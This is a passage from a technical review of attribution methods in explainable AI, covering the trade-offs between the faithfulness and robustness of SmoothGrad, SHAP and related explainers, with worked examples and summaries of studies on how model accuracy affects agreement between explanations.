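Smoothing can both improve and reduce faithfulness, as in the example of the lender who scores risk as $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The two applicants have the values (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). The table averages infidelity over three changes, which set the first warning sign, the second, or both to zero. SmoothGrad's noise is much larger than the 0.01 gap between each applicant's two signs.

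| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Zero for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant's attribution | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Second applicant's attribution | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Distance between the two | 1.41 | About 0 | 0 |
| Infidelity | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Distance from the gradient | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

Smoothing removes the instability and halves the infidelity, because removing one sign hardly changes the score while the other remains high. But it moves the attribution away from the gradient, which correctly describes tiny changes. Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness therefore depends on the size of the changes the attribution is supposed to describe.

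Yeh and colleagues, who use large changes, prove that smoothing can reduce infidelity. Their limit on the smoothed explainer's infidelity is the original explainer's average infidelity nearby, multiplied by

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's response to a change varies little between neighbouring inputs, relative to the size of the attribution's errors. $C_2$ is between 0 and 1, and it is small if those errors cancel when averaged. With $C_1 = 0.04$ and $C_2 = 0.3$, smoothing at least halves the infidelity. The guarantee holds only for $C_1$ below 0.25, where the denominator reaches zero, although the theorem is stated for values up to about 0.71.

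In their experiments on MNIST digits, smoothing reduced the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and that of Integrated Gradients from 2.75 to 1.52. For gradient-times-input on colour photographs, infidelity fell less, from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet. When they increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling but infidelity fell and then rose, so even by this measure the least sensitive explanations were not the most faithful.

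Lower infidelity did not necessarily help people either. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on captioned pictures of birds and frogs. Both were more than 95% accurate, but one relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people then used attributions to guess which half of the input each model had used. Smoothing cut the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but the share of correct guesses rose only from 47% to 50%, the level expected by chance. The share reached 88% with an explanation optimised for this same question, by minimising infidelity when one half of the input was removed.

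Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and report supporting experiments on six explainers and four network architectures. According to Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness is equivalent to matching the gradient if the changes to the input are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. Under that definition the plain gradient is perfectly faithful, so smoothing can only reduce faithfulness or leave it unchanged.

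The same applies to *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024), which defines the fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps. Smoothing therefore reduces fidelity by definition, but the gain in stability is an experimental finding. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. Smoothing raised the average SSIM between the two networks' gradient maps from 0.163 to 0.227, and the overlap between the maps' 500 highest-scoring pixels from 0.061 to 0.122. For Grad-CAM, whose maps were already very similar, SSIM fell slightly, from 0.872 to 0.846.

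Ye and Farnia also prove that SmoothGrad's dependence on any one training example vanishes as the noise grows. This guarantee has limited value because, if a function's output is bounded, its average gradient over a very wide noise distribution is close to zero everywhere. With unlimited smoothing, SmoothGrad therefore approaches the constant explainer, which gives every input the same explanation.

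Results are mixed under a third definition of faithfulness. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, explain many noisy copies of an input and build a confidence interval for each feature's median score. They then average only the scores inside the interval, which limits the influence of extreme values. On images, this slightly affected faithfulness for the original input but significantly increased faithfulness on noisy versions of it, which they call robust faithfulness.

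Changing the model can avoid the conflict. Tan and Tian prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model has robust explanations "for free". Yeh and colleagues found results consistent with this when they compared an ordinary MNIST network with one trained on digits altered to cause mistakes. SHAP's max-sensitivity fell from 0.35 on the ordinary network to 0.23 on the other, and its infidelity fell from 1.20 to 0.14. Part of the fall in infidelity may come from smaller model outputs, because infidelity is measured in squared units of the output and tends to be lower when outputs are smaller.

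### Choosing the balance

Tadesse and colleagues let the user decide how much faithfulness to give up. Instead of designing an explainer and then measuring its properties, they search for the attributions that minimise a weighted sum of penalties. With only faithfulness and robustness, and a finite set of inputs, the sum is

$$\lambda_F \sum_n \|E_n - \nabla f(x_n)\|^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n,m} S_{nm}\,\|E_n - E_m\|^2$$

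where $E_n$ is the attribution for input $x_n$ and $S_{nm}$ is larger for inputs that are more alike. The weights $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$ set the balance.

Suppose two neighbouring inputs lie on either side of a kink, with gradients of 1 and 0. The table gives the best attributions for different weights on robustness, with the weight on faithfulness fixed at 1 and the pair counted once.

| Weight on robustness | Attributions | Difference between them | Squared error against the gradients |
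|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Very large | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |

Here, halving the difference adds only a quarter of the error that complete agreement would add. A very large weight again produces a constant explanation, but it is better than zero because it equals the average gradient.

Tadesse and colleagues also consider smoothness (similar scores for similar features) and low complexity, and note that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear. Even a linear model is not enough if any of its weights is nonzero, because the complexity penalty they use is lowest when every score is zero.

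The justification for varying the weights on faithfulness and robustness comes from earlier user studies. People who checked models for compliance with rules did better with faithful explanations, while people who answered "what if" questions did better with robust ones. This supports measuring stability separately, since one fixed weighting would not suit both groups. But the method depends on how faithfulness is defined. Someone who cares about the effect of removing whole features would want a different faithfulness penalty, and might find less conflict with stability.

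### Do robust explanations lead to faithful ones?

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about explanations of models in general, including those of individual neurons. They argue that without robustness, several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can survive, so checking whether explanations hold up across runs, perturbations and new kinds of data should help researchers find the faithful ones.

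Filtering explanations with a robustness test raises the share of faithful ones only if faithful explanations pass more often than unfaithful ones. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate explanations are faithful. If 90% of the faithful ones and 30% of the others pass, 18 faithful and 24 unfaithful explanations remain, and the faithful share rises from 20% to 43%. If both kinds pass equally often, the share stays at 20%. If the model's output changes abruptly between similar inputs, faithful explanations may fail more often than smoothed ones, and the test would then lower the faithful share.

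Several earlier results show that unfaithful or misleading explanations can pass tests of these properties. The constant explainer always passes. XRAI's pneumothorax maps agreed more between a trained and a randomised network than between two trained ones. Choosing SHAP's background data with K-Means made reruns agree, but on attributions that usually differed from those computed with the full data.

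Lee and colleagues' own example also limits the argument. They imagine a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor", and a neuron that contributes to this choice. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either the profession or the gender. Only the first reading suggests that the model is biased. They accept that both readings can be reproducible, and that only their different predictions for new cases can decide between them. Rerunning the analysis on similar data would leave both readings possible, so a test would need a different case, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

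Yeh and colleagues' bound supports a weaker version of the claim. Testing robustness can help eliminate explanations that change far more than the model does, leaving fewer to test directly for faithfulness.

A stability measure can also take the model's behaviour into account. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Hanxiao Tan hides random parts of an image thousands of times. He estimates how strongly hiding each part affects the prediction and how strongly it affects the explanation, then computes the Spearman correlation between the two sets of estimates. A good explanation should change when the prediction changes. The constant explainer should score about zero because its explanation never changes. But in the published algorithm, both estimates add up the same random masks, so parts that happen to be visible more often score higher in both. This could give even a constant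 explainer a positive score, unless the software divides each part's total by the number of times it was visible.

### Four ways to handle predictive accuracy

The constant explainer gives the same attributions regardless of a model's predictive accuracy, but a real explainer's attributions may vary between models because the models have learned different things or make different predictions. Researchers have used four strategies to keep these differences from distorting their results.

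| Strategy | Example | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy is similar | Arun and colleagues report similar AUCs for their X-ray networks | Large differences in overall performance | Different diagnoses for the same patient |
| Match accuracy by selection | Bogaert and colleagues keep text classifiers whose accuracies do not differ significantly | Most of the effect of weaker models | Mistakes on different texts, unless a filter removes them |
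| Filter on unchanged predictions | Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar keep image pairs with the same top class | Explanations of different answers | Changes in confidence, and a sample that depends on the model |
| Make correctness part of the measure | Fel and colleagues separate pairs in which both networks are right from pairs in which one is wrong | The mixing of agreement with contradiction | Differences in how many and which images each network gets wrong |

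Bogaert and colleagues combined matching with a filter, which is stronger than either alone. Ye and Farnia's formulas are a simpler alternative to filtering. They explain the score for the image's given label, whichever class a network predicts, so both maps at least explain the same class. A network that confidently predicts another class may still compute that score in an unusual way.

Filtering can make the agreement score depend on accuracy again, because accuracy affects which images are kept. Suppose a test set has 100 easy images, on which explanations agree at 0.8, and 100 hard ones, on which they agree at 0.4. One pair of networks gives matching predictions for all the easy images and 20 hard ones, so its average agreement after filtering is 0.73. A more accurate pair gives matching predictions for all the easy images and 80 hard ones, so its average is 0.62. The second pair scores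 lower only because the filter keeps more of its hard images.

Elangovan and Ting avoided this by using only X-rays that every network classified correctly. This let them test all the networks on the same images, but it removed 28% of the test set, probably including many of the difficult cases where doctors would most want an explanation.

A measure that includes correctness doesn't have to discard every disagreement, but it can still depend on accuracy. The published formula for ReCo gives a lower score when the networks make fewer mistakes, even if the explainer separates the two groups equally well.

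Models that make the same predictions can still have very different feature attributions. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP attributions between models that gave the same predictions on 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the Spearman correlation between the attributions was below 0.5. Models of different types, such as linear models and collections of decision trees, disagreed more than models of the same type. In one case, two models both rated a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions contributed most to one model's prediction and age contributed most to the other's.

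"The same answers" means the same yes-or-no labels on the data. One model may give a probability of 0.51 where another gives 0.99, and they may also differ on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates by replacing features. As Thackshanaramana B notes in a proof, SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the features. Two models with identical outputs on all inputs, including the artificial ones, would therefore have identical exact SHAP values when computed with the same background. The disagreement must come from differences in output that the filter on labels does not detect.

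The evidence that model type causes the disagreement is also less clear than it looks. When models of the same type were trained on the same data split, their attributions had a correlation of 1.000 with no variation, as one would expect if the training procedure produced the same model each time. The 200 CamemBERT classifiers also shared a training set, but their attributions agreed far less because their seeds differed.

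### How accuracy relates to agreement

Agreement between explanations can change while predictive accuracy stays the same. When Ye and Farnia smoothed the gradient maps of their two ImageNet networks, the overlap between the top pixels doubled without any change to the networks or their predictions. Elangovan and Ting's X-ray networks were almost equally accurate, but further training changed their heatmaps by very different amounts.

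Accuracy can also change with little effect on how well explanations agree. Including the less accurate CamemBERT models hardly altered the correlations, but those models were still accurate, so the comparison can't rule out a larger effect among much less accurate models. Kiourti and colleagues got the same ranking of explainers for accurate and undertrained networks, but the robustness of the explanations could still have differed between the two.

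Two other studies suggest that checking a model's predictions can't replace testing its explanations. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Data-Driven Explanations Robust Against Out-of-Distribution Data?* that a model can still predict correctly but have unreliable explanations when the data differ from its training data. In *Robust Ranking Explanations*, Chen et al. (2023) trained models to keep the ranking of their most important features steady under attack, which made the explanations more robust while retaining predictive accuracy.

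By contrast, Fel and colleagues found that noise and wrong labels reduced the agreement between explanations for every explainer they tested. These results are compatible because severe damage makes networks learn unrelated patterns, so their explanations should differ, but the Rashomon effect means that undamaged networks can also differ, however accurate they are. A study could test how much accuracy matters by training many networks at each of several accuracy levels, from near chance to the best achievable. It could then compare their explanations on one fixed set of inputs, with and without a filter on predictions.

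### Computing a score and interpreting it

Most of these measures can be computed without knowing whether a prediction is correct. A hospital could compute stability, run-to-run agreement, repeatability and reproducibility on X-rays that have no diagnosis. Restricting the comparison to cases where the prediction stays the same requires only the model's outputs. Fel and colleagues' measures are the exception, because sorting the distances requires the correct labels.

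Interpreting the scores takes more information, and how much depends on whether the score is good or bad.

| Property | Needed to compute it | Needed to interpret a bad score | Needed to interpret a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Model, explainer and inputs | How much the model's behaviour changed | Faithfulness |
| Run-to-run agreement | Model, explainer and inputs | Only the explainer's settings | Faithfulness |
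| Repeatability and reproducibility | Several trained models | Whether the models predict alike and use the same features | Faithfulness to each model |
| Generalisability and consistency | Several trained models and correct labels | The models' accuracy, and how much they differ for other reasons | Faithfulness to each model |

Poor run-to-run agreement is the easiest result to act on without other tests. If a lender's explainer gives different main reasons each time it runs on the same applicant, the lender can reject any single list of reasons without measuring faithfulness or knowing whether the model is right about the applicant. If the reasons are the same on every run, the lender still has to check whether changing the listed features would affect the model's decision.

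Poor repeatability is harder to act on. If a hospital retrains its pneumonia detector and the heatmaps move from the edge of the X-ray to the lungs, the agreement score falls. But the new network may have stopped relying on a label printed in the corner, which would be an improvement. To check, the hospital could cover the label and compare how much each network's prediction changes, then test both networks on X-rays from another hospital.
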